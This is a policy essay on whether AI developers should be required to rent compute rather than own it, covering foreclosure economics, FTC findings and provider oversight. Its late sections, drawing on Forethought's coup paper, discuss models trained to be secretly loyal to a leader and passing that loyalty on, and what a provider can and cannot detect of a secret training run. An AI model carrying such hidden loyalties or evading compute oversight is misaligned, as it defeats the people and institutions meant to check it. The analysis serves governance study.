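# Separating AI developers from the hardware they train and run their models on

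## What it would mean to make AI developers rent their hardware

Companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, need enormous amounts of computing power, or compute. Some own the hardware that supplies it, while others rent from cloud companies, which charge customers for remote access to computers in data centers. Under a duty to rent, AI developers above some size would have to get their compute from a provider that they do not control and that does not control them. Lawyers call this kind of rule structural separation because it forbids one company from owning two successive stages of supply, in this case the hardware and the models that run on it.

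### What the machines do

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters, together with a program that applies them. To train one, a developer feeds the program a batch of text, has it predict each next fragment (a token, roughly a short word), measures how wrong the predictions were, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that would have made them less wrong. Then comes the next batch. A common rule of thumb for the total arithmetic is

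$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, round numbers for illustration. Training it takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The work runs on accelerators, chips specialized for AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. One accelerator that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 475 years. Ten thousand of them would finish in two and a half weeks, provided they stay in step.

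The hard part is keeping the chips synchronized. After each batch, they have to combine their adjustments to the model before any of them can start the next, so one slow connection leaves thousands of chips idle. Developers therefore put the chips in one building or campus and connect them with very fast cables. They can split a training run between distant sites, but this makes training slower and takes more engineering work.

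Running a finished model (inference) takes less computation than training, at roughly $2N$ operations per token. One chip could do the arithmetic for a thousand-token answer from the example model in about half a second. Inference requires a lot of computation only because so many people ask for answers. It can be spread over more places than training can, since each user's request can be processed separately.

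Most of Anthropic's compute spending goes to training, research and internal use. The company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the share spent on serving customers at 27% at most. Anthropic also runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so the same chips may be used to train a model one week and serve customers the next. This makes it hard to write a rule that applies only to training hardware.

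Colossus 1, a data center that Elon Musk's companies built in Memphis, holds more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and draws over 300 megawatts, according to Daily Maverick (2026). A campus planned in Ohio could reach 8 gigawatts, roughly the output of eight nuclear power plants. Few places have that much electricity to spare, and few companies can pay for the substations, cooling and cabling that must be in place before any chips can run. Companies that operate data centers at this scale are called hyperscalers, and three of them, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, lead the cloud business.

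### Five things that can have five owners

A data center combines several things that can be separated. It needs an electricity supply and a building with wiring and cooling, called a powered shell. The building houses the chips and their networking. Operating the data center involves two jobs that different people can do. One is keeping the building cool, and the other is administering the computers and deciding what software runs on them. The last component is the model itself.

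The Ohio campus, in Pike County, splits roles among companies in almost every possible way. SB Energy (2026), a subsidiary of the Japanese group SoftBank, announced in August that it would build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. SoftBank and SB Energy will also build at least 10 gigawatts of new generating capacity to power it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data centre in US* (2026). The site will run only Nvidia's chips. It is less clear who will own the chips. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) mentions separate talks between Nvidia and OpenAI about financing chip purchases, which could total $350 billion over the life of the project.

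Nvidia has a further role that fits none of the five layers. It agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of the tenant's lease and power payments to the landlord, SB Energy, under certain conditions, according to a securities filing reported in Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). It is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, according to NVIDIA's announcement (2026). In return, the building is closed to every other maker's chips. On paper Nvidia owns neither the site nor the model, so a rule-maker who looked only at formal ownership would miss its role.

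AI developers can also rent their chips from a separate owner. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a financing vehicle that bought Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, guarantees $29 billion of it.

The layers also differ in how long they last and what they cost. Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom run five years, while some of its power and building arrangements run 20, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), which draws on the prospectus Anthropic filed in October ahead of its planned share sale. The building will outlast several generations of chips. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, estimates that a powered shell rents for about $2 million per megawatt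 a year, against about $16 million in recent deals for complete compute with Nvidia's newest chips. Real contracts surely vary, but if these estimates are roughly right, a rule that barred developers from owning buildings but not chips would cover about an eighth of what they pay for compute.

"Owning compute" might therefore mean holding legal title to the chips or the building, leasing the hardware for exclusive use over its whole working life, or having the administrator access that controls what runs on it. These definitions can give very different answers. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. At the end of June, it had also committed roughly $321.4 billion to leases due to begin between then and 2028, according to Global Data Center Hub. It owns very little by the first definition, but by the other two it is assembling one of the largest fleets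 in the industry.

### Two kinds of separation

A separation rule can restrict either compute providers or AI developers. Provider-side separation forbids companies that sell compute from owning AI models or products that compete with their customers'. Asad Ramzanali proposed such a rule in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, a winter 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology. He would require Amazon, Microsoft and Google to divest their cloud businesses, and he would bar hyperscalers from operating both the infrastructure and the models, applications and software services that depend on it. He cites older American precedents, including the separation of railroads from coal mines and of banks from commerce.

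Developer-side separation bars AI developers from owning or controlling the large-scale hardware they use. Suppose Anthropic trained Claude on its own chips in its own building and never rented the capacity to anyone else. A developer-side rule would forbid this, but Ramzanali's rule would allow it because Anthropic would not be anyone's provider.

Detailed proposals to make AI developers rent their hardware are hard to find. Aguirre (2024) comes close in *On Labs and Fabs*, which maps the ties among 25 companies in the AI supply chain. He asks whether unbundling like that of electricity and railways might be relevant to AI, especially for arrangements in which third parties report on what developers do, but he leaves the question open. This reason for unbundling differs from the usual reason for separating a network from the businesses that use it, which in the cloud market would be fair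 pricing.

The two rules have much the same effect on a company that both sells compute and trains models. Both would require Google to give up either its cloud business or Gemini. The rules differ in how they treat companies that only sell compute or only train models, and the effect on those companies depends a good deal on who owns which hardware today.

### Who owns and who rents in late 2026

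The table below simplifies several companies' positions. Hyperscalers sometimes look for capacity elsewhere. Microsoft signed a letter of intent in March for a West Virginia campus that belongs to Nscale, a newer cloud company, and then withdrew, according to Asianet Newsable's *This Nvidia-Backed Cloud Computing Firm Is Reportedly In Talks*. Meta has long been the clearest example of a developer with data centers for its own use, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) suggests that it may be entering the rental market in some form. OpenAI is planning a $20 billion campus near Savannah, which The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI in Georgia* (2026) describes as the company's own project, although a developer's name on a campus is weak evidence of who will own the buildings or the chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion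 on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the most recent account of the companies that supply Anthropic, based on the October prospectus.

| Company | Hardware of its own | Dealings with others | Sources and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Owns a leading cloud; designs its own accelerators (TPUs) | Supplies Anthropic, and competes with it | Issues in Science and Technology, winter 2026; Forlini, October 2026 |
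| Amazon | Owns the largest cloud; designs its own chips | Supplies Anthropic, and competes with it | Issues in Science and Technology, winter 2026; Forlini, October 2026 |
| Microsoft | Owns the second-largest cloud; designs some of its chips | Supplies Anthropic, and competes with it | Issues in Science and Technology, winter 2026; Forlini, October 2026 |
| Meta | Among the five largest hyperscalers by spending; 5-gigawatt project in Louisiana | Reported talks with Anthropic about a $10 billion lease | Daily Maverick, May 2026; SiliconANGLE, July 2026; The Straits Times, August 2026 |
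| SpaceX, which owns xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 1 gigawatt at its Colossus sites | Rents out capacity to Anthropic, on GPUs that SpaceX owns | The Straits Times, August 2026; Forlini, October 2026 |
| OpenAI | Plans a $20 billion campus in Georgia | Relies on cloud companies; 20-year lease in Ohio, with first capacity due in 2028 | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution and Lilly, August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Little: $482 million of property and equipment in the first half of 2026 | Rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX; leases some chips and sites directly | Forlini, October 2026; Global Data Center Hub, November 2026 |

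A provider-side rule would cover Google, Amazon and Microsoft, as Ramzanali intends. It would presumably also cover SpaceX, which rents out GPUs and has its own model, Grok. It would not cover Meta unless Meta rented out hardware, and it would affect OpenAI and Anthropic only through their suppliers.

A developer-side rule would add Meta to the list. It might also cover OpenAI and Anthropic, depending on the meaning of "control", which both companies are making harder to define.

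### Renters are moving closer to the hardware

A developer that rents from a cloud company gets working machines that someone else administers. A developer can also lease the building and the chips separately and hire a contractor to operate the facility. It still rents its hardware, but without a cloud company as intermediary. Anthropic has spent much of 2026 moving from the first arrangement toward the second.

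In June, Reuters relayed a report that Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease American data centers, with a combined capacity of over 1 gigawatt, and planned to manage them itself. Anthropic had also discussed having Google guarantee its lease payments, according to CNA's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google*. In August, Anthropic announced a joint platform called Theseus Infrastructure with the Singaporean investment firm GIC and the asset manager Macquarie (2026). Macquarie's funds and GIC will own the platform and provide most of the equity for each site, and Anthropic will be the anchor tenant. The partners did not say who will supply the rest of the equity, but if Anthropic does, it will own part of the data centers it rents.

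The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reported in September that Anthropic was in early talks to lease up to 1 gigawatt of capacity directly from another landlord, this one majority-owned by the investment firm Apollo. 杨, in *报道：Anthropic洽谈租赁最高1GW数据中心容量，相关投资至少400亿美元*, identifies the landlord as Stream Data Centers. Anthropic would have to provide financial backing for the lease and raise money separately for the chips, which might be Google's TPUs or Nvidia's GPUs. Google might provide credit support, though the extent was not yet settled. A full gigawatt would require at least $40 billion. The talks may not lead to a deal.

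The October prospectus named the strategy Anthropic Direct. According to Forlini, outside partners secure the land and power and continue to manage the facilities, and Anthropic leases what it needs from them for $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. She describes this as "essentially standing up its own data centers", which is too strong if "own" has its ordinary sense. But the description is partly right, because Anthropic chooses the site and the chips, has sole use of the facility, and presents the program to investors as a way to depend less on suppliers that are also its rivals.

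OpenAI is moving in the same direction. Lilly describes the Ohio campus as the first that OpenAI has leased directly, and interprets the deal as an attempt to rely less on the hyperscalers. But both companies still rent computing power in the ordinary way. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic was in advanced talks this autumn to buy about another $45 billion of computing power from Nscale, on top of about $44.6 billion already committed.

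A ban on *owning* hardware would leave most of these arrangements legal, while a ban on *controlling* it could outlaw many of them. The length of the contracts is also a problem for regulators. A 20-year lease on a building that opens in 2028 runs to 2048, so a rule introduced in the meantime would have to either exempt such leases, which would mean exempting much of the industry for years, or break them, which would affect the lenders who financed the buildings.

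### What a rule-maker has to decide

Whoever drafts the rule must first decide what harm it is meant to prevent. If the concern is that Google or Amazon could cut off a rival developer's supply of chips, the rule has to cover companies that sell compute, and Anthropic's leases hardly matter. Meta's data centers and Anthropic Direct matter a great deal if the concern is instead that a developer could train something dangerous on its own machines, with no outsider in a position to notice or stop it. Cloud prices are then a secondary issue.

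The choice of which harm to prevent largely determines whom the rule should bind, but regulators must still decide whether to test for legal title to the hardware or control over it. Title is easy to check, but a developer can easily avoid holding it. Control is more closely related to either harm, but testing for it requires an official to read the leases and decide which tenant really controls the hardware.

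If every AI developer had to rent, the chips and buildings would still belong to somebody, such as SB Energy, Macquarie's funds, or a cloud company newly separated from its models. Those owners would have power over developers, who need the hardware and would no longer have the option of building their own.

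## The competition argument: hardware owners that compete with their customers

Google rents accelerators to Anthropic and also sells Gemini, a rival to Anthropic's Claude. When Claude does well, Google collects more rent but may lose sales of Gemini. A supplier in this position can sometimes profit by denying its rival an input or offering it on worse terms. Economists call this foreclosure. Most of the competition case for separating hardware from models depends on how often foreclosure would be profitable.

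The crudest way for a provider to hold back a competing developer is to refuse it chips, either by declining to renew a contract or by saying it has none to spare. It can also raise the price. The order of deliveries is harder to police, because two developers may have identical contracts, yet one gets its new chips in March and the other in July. A large training run needs thousands of chips at once, so the developer that waits until July may be unable to start before then. A provider that delivers everything on time still learns from a big order roughly when the customer's next model is coming and how large it will be. A provider that invests in a developer can also require it to spend the money on the provider's own cloud, which makes leaving expensive.

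### When refusal pays

Suppose an hour on an accelerator costs its owner $2 and a rival developer pays $3 for it, so that renting earns the owner $1. (These are round numbers for illustration.) If the owner refuses, some of the rival's business will move to the owner's own model, where the owner makes $4 an hour after paying for the hardware. Call the share that moves *d*. Refusal gives up $1 and gains four times *d*, so it pays when

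$$4d > 1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad d > 25\%$$

A lot depends on whether the rival can rent somewhere else. If it can get similar chips from another cloud within a week, *d* is close to zero and the owner has given up a dollar an hour for almost nothing.

The 25% figure also holds only if the owner can avoid the $2 cost of hours nobody uses. An owner that has already bought the chips can't recover that money. It gives up $3 for each hour it refuses to rent and earns $6 for each hour of business it takes from the rival, so refusing is profitable only if more than half of the rival's business moves to the owner.

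| State of the hardware market | Owner earns by renting to the rival ($ an hour) | Owner earns by refusing ($ an hour) | Refusal pays when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner can avoid the cost of unused hours | 1 | 4*d* | *d* > 25% |
| The owner has already paid, and unused hours stay idle | 3 | 6*d* | *d* > 50% |
| Other renters are waiting and will pay $3 | 1 | 4*d* + (1 − *d*) | *d* > 0 |
| The owner's own model is short of hardware | 1 | 4 | always |

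A chip shortage makes refusing to rent to a rival more profitable. If other renters are waiting, the owner can use part of each refused hour to serve customers who switch from the rival and rent out the rest at the usual price, so it comes out ahead as soon as anyone switches. If people are already waiting to use the owner's own model, it can fill the whole hour at a $4 margin without taking any customers from the rival. An owner in that position would refuse even if it had no wish to hurt anyone, so a regulator would find no motive beyond the shortage.

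Rivals still rent to each other, as SpaceX does to Anthropic, probably because the price is high enough. An owner that could make $4 from an hour of hardware time will still rent it out for more than $6, and a developer with more demand than hardware may well pay that.

Foreclosure theories like this one face an old objection, which *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) traces to Robert Bork, Richard Posner and other American antitrust scholars. A company with a monopoly on an input can already take the whole monopoly profit through the input's price, so it gains nothing by driving out the businesses that buy it. Suppose the rival's model is better than the owner's and brings in $7 an hour before rent. The rival could then pay almost $7 an hour for the hardware. The owner would make nearly $5 by renting to it, more than the $4 it would make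 if all the rival's customers switched to the owner's model.

The objection is weaker when a contract fixes the price, or when the rival threatens something bigger than this year's model sales. Barnett accepts that the American case against Microsoft rested on a coherent theory of the second kind. Netscape's browser threatened the position of Windows, so Microsoft had reason to block it even at some cost. He also reports that ChatGPT now competes to some extent with Google's search engine, and that threat might matter more to Google than a few years' rent.

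### What the FTC found in the contracts

The best evidence on actual terms comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about their partnerships. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) presents what FTC staff learned and draws on company evidence up to September 2024. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they said their work was not a formal economic analysis.

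Public reports put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's in Anthropic at $2.55 billion. All three cloud companies also develop their own models, as the FTC noted when it released the study.

The contracts required the developers to spend a large part of each investment on the investor's cloud, which FTC staff call circular spending. Anthropic's 2023 deal with Amazon, for example, committed Anthropic to spending $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. One cloud company noted internally that it risked little, because it could resell the hardware or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. The last two rows of the table describe this sort of owner.

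The passages on confidential information are probably the most worrying. At least one cloud company could see how many customers its partner had and followed its weekly revenue trends. Another wrote that its partnership gave it a "multi-year crystal ball" into what AI infrastructure would need. At least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models, and at least one saw the partnership as a stopgap until its own model became competitive. Some partners also exchanged engineers, whom one company called "the primary vehicle" for transferring knowledge of technology and intellectual property. Renting out hardware would not by itself give a cloud company all of this. A cloud company with no shares in its customer would know how many chips the customer used, but it would have no obvious claim to the customer's training methods.

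Some of the terms limited what the developers could do. OpenAI used Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider from 2019. At least one contract in effect prevented a developer from releasing a new model on its own before launching it on its partner's cloud. But the partners also got good treatment, including discounts that were sometimes much larger than certain advertised ones. (FTC staff could not tell how these compared with the discounts that other large customers negotiate in private.)

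Developers without a partner had more trouble getting chips. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed GPUs in short bursts and couldn't sign long contracts. Others reported waiting months for accelerators. The FTC staff say a cloud company might limit other developers' access to help its partner, but they do not report that any company did so. The shortages they document would have hurt small customers under any ownership, because an independent provider with too few chips would also have favored customers that could sign for five years.

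Owning a stake in a rival does, however, give a hardware owner less reason to refuse to rent to it. Suppose the owner in the earlier example holds 15% of a rival that makes $4 an hour after rent. Refusing that rival now costs the owner $1 an hour in rent plus its 60-cent share of the profits, so 40% of the rival's business, rather than 25%, would have to move to the owner before refusal became profitable.

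The owner's stake in its partner has the opposite effect on a third developer in which the owner holds no shares. Suppose the owner gives up $1 by turning this developer away, and 15% of the developer's business goes to the owner's model and 30% to the partner's. The owner makes 60 cents from its own new customers. If the partner rents the extra hardware from the owner, the owner makes another 30 cents, for a total of 90 cents. Its share of the partner's new profits adds 18 cents, which brings the total to $1.08 and makes refusal profitable. A rule aimed at this problem would have to cover minority stakes as well as outright ownership.

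### A formal model, one layer up

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a more general version of the same trade-off, in which a single company runs an AI model, sells application makers access to it, and has its own application. The paper does not model chips or data centers, so applying it to hardware means assuming that AI developers depend on cloud companies roughly as application makers depend on AI developers.

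The company first commits to a price for access and to a quality of service for each application, including its own. Quality here covers things like speed and reliability. The other application makers, all identical, decide whether to enter the market and how much work to put into their products. Consumers then choose. An application's quality is a weighted average of the service it receives, with weight $\alpha$, and its maker's own effort. The gap between the service the company gives itself and the service it gives each rival comes out as

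$$\Delta q^* = \frac{G - L}{\gamma}, \qquad G = s_U\,(1 + s - s_U)\,m_U\,\alpha, \qquad L = \frac{\eta\,\rho\,p}{q_i^*}$$

Here $m_U$ is the company's profit margin on its own application, $s_U$ is that application's market share, and $s$ is each rival's share. The access price is $p$, the chance that a rival enters is $\rho$, and $\eta$ measures how strongly entry responds to the quality of service. Rivals receive service of quality $q_i^*$, and $\gamma$ sets how steeply the cost of service rises with its quality.

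The company discriminates if $G$, its gain from having a better application than everyone else, is larger than $L$, the access revenue it loses when bad service drives customers away. A high margin on its own product therefore makes discrimination worse, while a high access price or customers who leave easily make it milder. This is the earlier comparison between $4 of diverted business and $1 of rent, except that the company can now degrade the service gradually instead of cutting it off.

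A two-period extension is more relevant to hardware than the basic result. In the first period, the company treats everyone well while they build on its service. In the second, once switching has become hard, it lowers the quality until its customers are only just willing to stay. A developer that has spent a year rewriting its software for one cloud company's chips is in a similar position, and the FTC staff list technical switching costs among their concerns.

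If a hardware owner did discriminate against customers it competes with, it would be hard to prove. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, developers complained that the previous version had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that an ordinary shortage of computing power during a training run could look the same from outside. To test for discrimination, Besanson proposes sending identical requests through a company's own product and its paid interface for months.

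The numbers for individual companies are much less convincing than the mechanism. Besanson reports a service gap of about 0.27 for Google, on a scale from 0 to 1, but readers cannot reconstruct it from the published inputs, although Besanson says they can. With Google's inputs ($\alpha$ of 0.80, a margin of 0.40, 20 rivals and $\gamma$ of 1), $G$ cannot exceed about 0.084 whatever the market shares are, and $L$ only makes the gap smaller. The entry for Microsoft also rests on the claim that Microsoft has no foundation model of its own, which conflicts with the FTC's findings. Besanson warns that these figures are illustrative, but they are better ignored.

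The assumption that many identical small customers face one supplier fits the hardware market poorly. Anthropic rents from four large companies and signs contracts worth tens of billions of dollars, so it can bargain. A startup has fewer suppliers to choose from, but it also has less business worth taking. The most exposed developer is probably a mid-sized one, big enough to trouble a supplier it competes with but too small to have four suppliers. Besanson prefers neutrality rules and treats structural separation as a last resort because it would sacrifice the savings from running both businesses together.

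### Khan's six reasons to separate

Before she chaired the FTC during its study of AI partnerships, the legal scholar Lina Khan made a broader case for separation. In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), she identified six justifications for American rules that kept railroads, banks, television networks and telephone companies out of neighboring businesses. Some of these justifications apply to AI hardware much better than others.

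Her central reason for separation is to remove conflicts of interest, which applies directly to any company that both rents out accelerators and sells models. Another is to stop a dominant company from using its profits in one market to finance its expansion into the next. That applies to hyperscalers too, but they have also used those profits to finance OpenAI and Anthropic, so cutting off the money would hurt independent developers as well as in-house ones.

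Khan's third justification is resilience. The rules for banks were partly meant to keep losses in commercial businesses from bringing down the bank. Circular spending creates a similar risk because a cloud company whose partner fails loses its investment and a very large customer at once. Separation would remove the investment, but the cloud company could still depend on one customer. SB Energy's Ohio campus will depend on OpenAI's rent, which is why Nvidia's guarantee matters so much.

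The goal of media diversity, which justified limits on television networks, is only loosely connected to chips. One could argue that because people increasingly get their information from chatbots, no hardware owner should decide which ones exist. That is an argument for having many developers, and it supports separation only if separation would produce more of them.

Preventing excessive concentration of power is a better reason for separation, because a company that controls both the hardware and a leading model has a lot of power. But separation leaves the hardware just as concentrated as before, unless the rule also breaks up the hardware business.

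Her last justification is that a flat ban is easier to administer than a duty to behave fairly. A regulator can check who owns a company without measuring how quickly it replaces a customer's broken machines. Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua made a related point in *Compute and Antitrust* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), where they said competition lawyers had paid too little attention to hardware. They argued that because compute is physical, bulky and countable, regulators can detect abuses and order remedies more easily than with talent, which can quit, or with data, whose value varies and whose transfer may violate privacy rules. By their figures, three companies already held 61% of the cloud market.

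Chips are easy to count, but counting them does not show who controls them. A ban is easy to administer only if it is based on something simple like legal title, and such a ban would not cover leases like Anthropic's.

### Barnett's reply

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers help competition, while regulators fear they harm it. Cloud companies are good at raising money and building infrastructure, and AI developers are good at research, so a contract between them is an ordinary division of labor. Without Microsoft's money and hardware, he suggests, OpenAI might still be a little-known startup, because venture capitalists were unlikely to risk so much on a company with no proven business. Supporters of a ban on such deals should show how a company like OpenAI could have entered the market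 as quickly without one.

His best evidence is that if Microsoft was trying to lock in OpenAI, it failed. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to OpenAI's cloud business in return for a right of first refusal, and in October it gave that up too. That year OpenAI also signed with Google Cloud and agreed to buy $11.9 billion of capacity from CoreWeave, a specialized cloud company.

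Owning hardware did not win Microsoft or Google the chatbot market either. According to figures that Barnett cites for December 2025, ChatGPT had about 75% of the American market, Microsoft's Copilot 9.4% and Google's Gemini almost 6%. Microsoft and Google are two of the largest hardware owners in the world, yet they were far behind OpenAI, which rented its hardware. Market shares can change quickly, but anyone who argues that control of hardware decides who wins has to explain these.

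Barnett also counts 648 investments by 13 large technology companies in AI firms between July 2019 and December 2025. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the firms make applications or tools, where entry is fairly cheap, whereas the dispute is about the few that train large models.

Barnett is also inconsistent about the cost of entry. He first takes the large sums flowing into startups as a sign that capital requirements are not a barrier, but later argues that OpenAI may have needed a cloud company's backing to enter at all. If the later argument is right, as seems likely, cloud companies had considerable influence over which developers got started. They may have used it well, but that influence is a reason not to rely on competition alone in this market.

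The FTC's evidence and Barnett's conflict less than they first appear to. The FTC's documents stop in September 2024, before the exclusivity ended, and its accounts of startups without chips concern companies that his article barely discusses. Barnett shows that the most successful developer freed itself from exclusive reliance on its supplier once it had grown large enough to bargain. It is unclear whether a smaller one could have done the same. Barnett would answer that antitrust law protects competition, not particular competitors, so a few startups left without chips prove nothing unless they were at least as efficient as the companies that got them. That is a fair statement of American law, but a startup can hardly prove its efficiency if it never got to train its model.

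Developers seem to take the danger seriously. Anthropic's direct leases could be evidence for either side, since they suggest that it is worth paying to stop depending on a rival, and also that a large developer can do so without any new law.

### Developers that own hardware and rent to nobody

These concerns give little reason to stop a developer from owning hardware for its own use. For years, Meta trained models in its own data centers without renting chips to anyone. A company in that position has no customers to refuse or overcharge, and no confidential orders to read. The arithmetic above doesn't apply to it, because it has no rent to lose and no rival renting from it.

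A developer can foreclose its rivals by renting scarce chips as well as by buying them. When one cloud company complained internally about "hoarding behavior", according to the FTC, it meant a few large customers renting GPUs at steep discounts. A developer that leases every chip in a building for 20 years keeps them from its competitors just as effectively as one that buys them. If hoarding is the problem, the remedy is to limit how many chips one developer can hold, whether it owns or rents them.

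Owning chips may also be cheaper than renting them. In the earlier example, a developer with its own chips pays $2 an hour while its rival pays $3 to rent. Requiring developers to rent would remove this advantage by making the first developer pay $3 as well. The rival would save nothing, and users of the first developer's model might pay more.

A better argument concerns the providers. If the largest developers all build for themselves, independent cloud companies lose the customers that would let them grow, and smaller developers have fewer places to rent. The FTC staff raise a similar worry about exclusive contracts that keep big customers away from competing clouds. A duty to rent would send the largest developers' business to independent providers. This argument would be stronger in a slump, since independent providers don't seem short of business in 2026, judging by Anthropic's commitments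 to Nscale.

Barnett does not discuss a duty to rent, but his reasoning weighs against one. He leaves each company's choice between building and buying to competition, and warns that obstacles to partnerships would push companies to build when buying suits them better. A duty to rent would cause the opposite problem by forcing them to buy when building suits them better. It would also stop a developer from building its own data center, which is its best response to a provider that overcharges.

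The competition argument supports restricting companies that rent hardware to their rivals, at least when chips are scarce and customers can't easily leave. It gives little reason to restrict a developer that keeps its hardware to itself, except that doing so might help independent providers grow. The case for making that developer rent from another company has to rest on other reasons, such as the value of letting an outsider see what the developer is doing with the machines.

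## The oversight argument: an outside company that can see and stop a developer's work

A developer with its own data centers can start a large training run without telling anybody outside the company. A developer that rents gets its chips from another company, which knows how many it has supplied and can switch them off. The oversight argument for requiring developers to rent is that the supplier makes it harder for a developer, or a few of its leaders, to act alone. This argument applies even to a developer that doesn't rent out hardware to others.

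Its strength depends on what the provider can learn about its customer's work, and on whether the provider would do anything about it.

### What a provider knows without reading its customer's code

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, suggest using compute providers much as governments use banks against money laundering. Banks must identify their customers, keep records and block some payments. Compute providers could do the same for the few companies that train the largest models, acting as what the paper calls securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. The scheme builds on the fact that many developers already rent their hardware, and the paper does not propose requiring developers to rent.

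As a securer, the provider guards the building, runs firewalls and keeps one customer's work apart from another's. It can see from its own systems who has entered the building and how much data is leaving, but without access to the customer's software, it can't tell whether a large outgoing file is a backup or a stolen model. Heim and colleagues think such measures stop most opportunistic attackers if the customer is careful too, but almost certainly don't stop hackers working for a government. This role mostly protects the developer from outsiders, so it adds little to the case for watching the developer.

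Record keeping is more useful for that purpose. The provider already needs the customer's name, the type and number of chips, and the hours of use to send a bill. A customer could give a false name, but the provider knows how many chips it supplied. After an accident or a crime, these records can link the computing involved to a company. But they don't show whether 30,000 chips rented for three months trained a tutoring program or a hacking tool.

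As a verifier, a cloud provider checks what customers say about their work. Training a model and serving its users produce different patterns of power use and network traffic, so the provider can probably tell which one a customer is doing and estimate how much computation it takes. It can't confirm which data the model learned from, or whether the developer ran a safety test it claims to have run, because either check would require access to the customer's code or data. Cloud companies promise not to look at these except to keep the machines working or when the law requires it. Some chips have a sealed area that could certify a single fact about a program without revealing the rest, but as of 2024 nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

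The crudest form of enforcement is technically easy, since a provider can already close a customer's account. But a provider can't identify one dangerous model among the many a customer is running and stop only that one. It also has no general legal duty to stop anybody. Heim and colleagues cite a 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report large clusters of chips and providers to report large training runs by foreign customers, but it did not require providers to stop a run because the resulting model might be dangerous.

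All this assumes that the provider operates the machines. Cloud companies control the network even when a customer installs all its own software. A landlord that leases out only a building and its power supply knows much less. Under leases like those in Anthropic Direct, it might know little more than how much electricity the tenant uses and who enters the building. It could still cut the power, but that would stop everything in the building. If such a lease satisfied a duty to rent, the duty would add very little oversight.

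### Three ways AI could help a small group seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, describes the most dramatic danger that an outside provider might help prevent. The paper considers future AI systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning and hacking. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. If machines could do their work, a few people could take over a country without persuading many others. Forethought identifies three risk factors.

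An AI workforce could be loyal only to the leader of an institution. Forethought imagines military robots that developers have trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no guidance on which comes first. Renting hardware from an outside company would hardly help in that case, because the danger lies in whom the robots obey, and an army may well run them on its own hardware. Renting might help a little inside an AI company, where a chief executive who had replaced the engineers with obedient AI systems would still have to deal with people at the compute provider, unless the provider had replaced its engineers too.

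A chief executive might also order the company's AI systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models could do the same to their successors, some of which could eventually control weapons. Training a model to have a hidden loyalty may take no more chips or hours than ordinary training, so the provider's records would look normal. Auditors would have to examine the model, its training data and the code to find the loyalty, as Forethought recommends.

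Renting could do most about exclusive access, where a few people keep a very capable system to themselves. Forethought expects that a leading project could run millions of copies of such a system at once, and copies need chips. By the rule of thumb of $2N$ operations per token, a million copies of a model with 100 billion parameters, each writing 50 tokens a second, would perform

$$10^6 \times 50 \times 2 \times 10^{11} = 10^{19}$$

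operations a second. That would keep about 25,000 chips busy at the speed assumed earlier for training, and probably more in practice. A provider would certainly notice that 25,000 chips were busy. It couldn't tell them apart from chips that were answering paying customers' questions, so it would know the scale of the work but not its purpose.

Renting would therefore somewhat reduce the risk from exclusive access but do almost nothing about the two kinds of loyalty. Forethought's summary recommends that developers share information about how they use compute and give several independent parties access to their most capable systems, and that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier. It does not recommend separating developers from their hardware.

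Forethought makes the general point that a leader who wants power may first remove the safeguards in the way, so the best safeguards are ones the leader can't remove alone. This supports renting, because a chief executive can dismiss the company's own safety team but not the staff of the company that rents it the hardware.

### One secret training run on two kinds of hardware

Suppose a chief executive wants to train a model without the board or the government knowing. The run takes 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, it needs about 32,000 chips for 90 days. Suppose also that the law requires developers to report runs of this size, and requires outside providers to keep records and ask what large jobs are for. The table compares a developer that owns its hardware with one that rents from a cloud company.

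| Step | Hardware | Who must know | Who can refuse | What evidence remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
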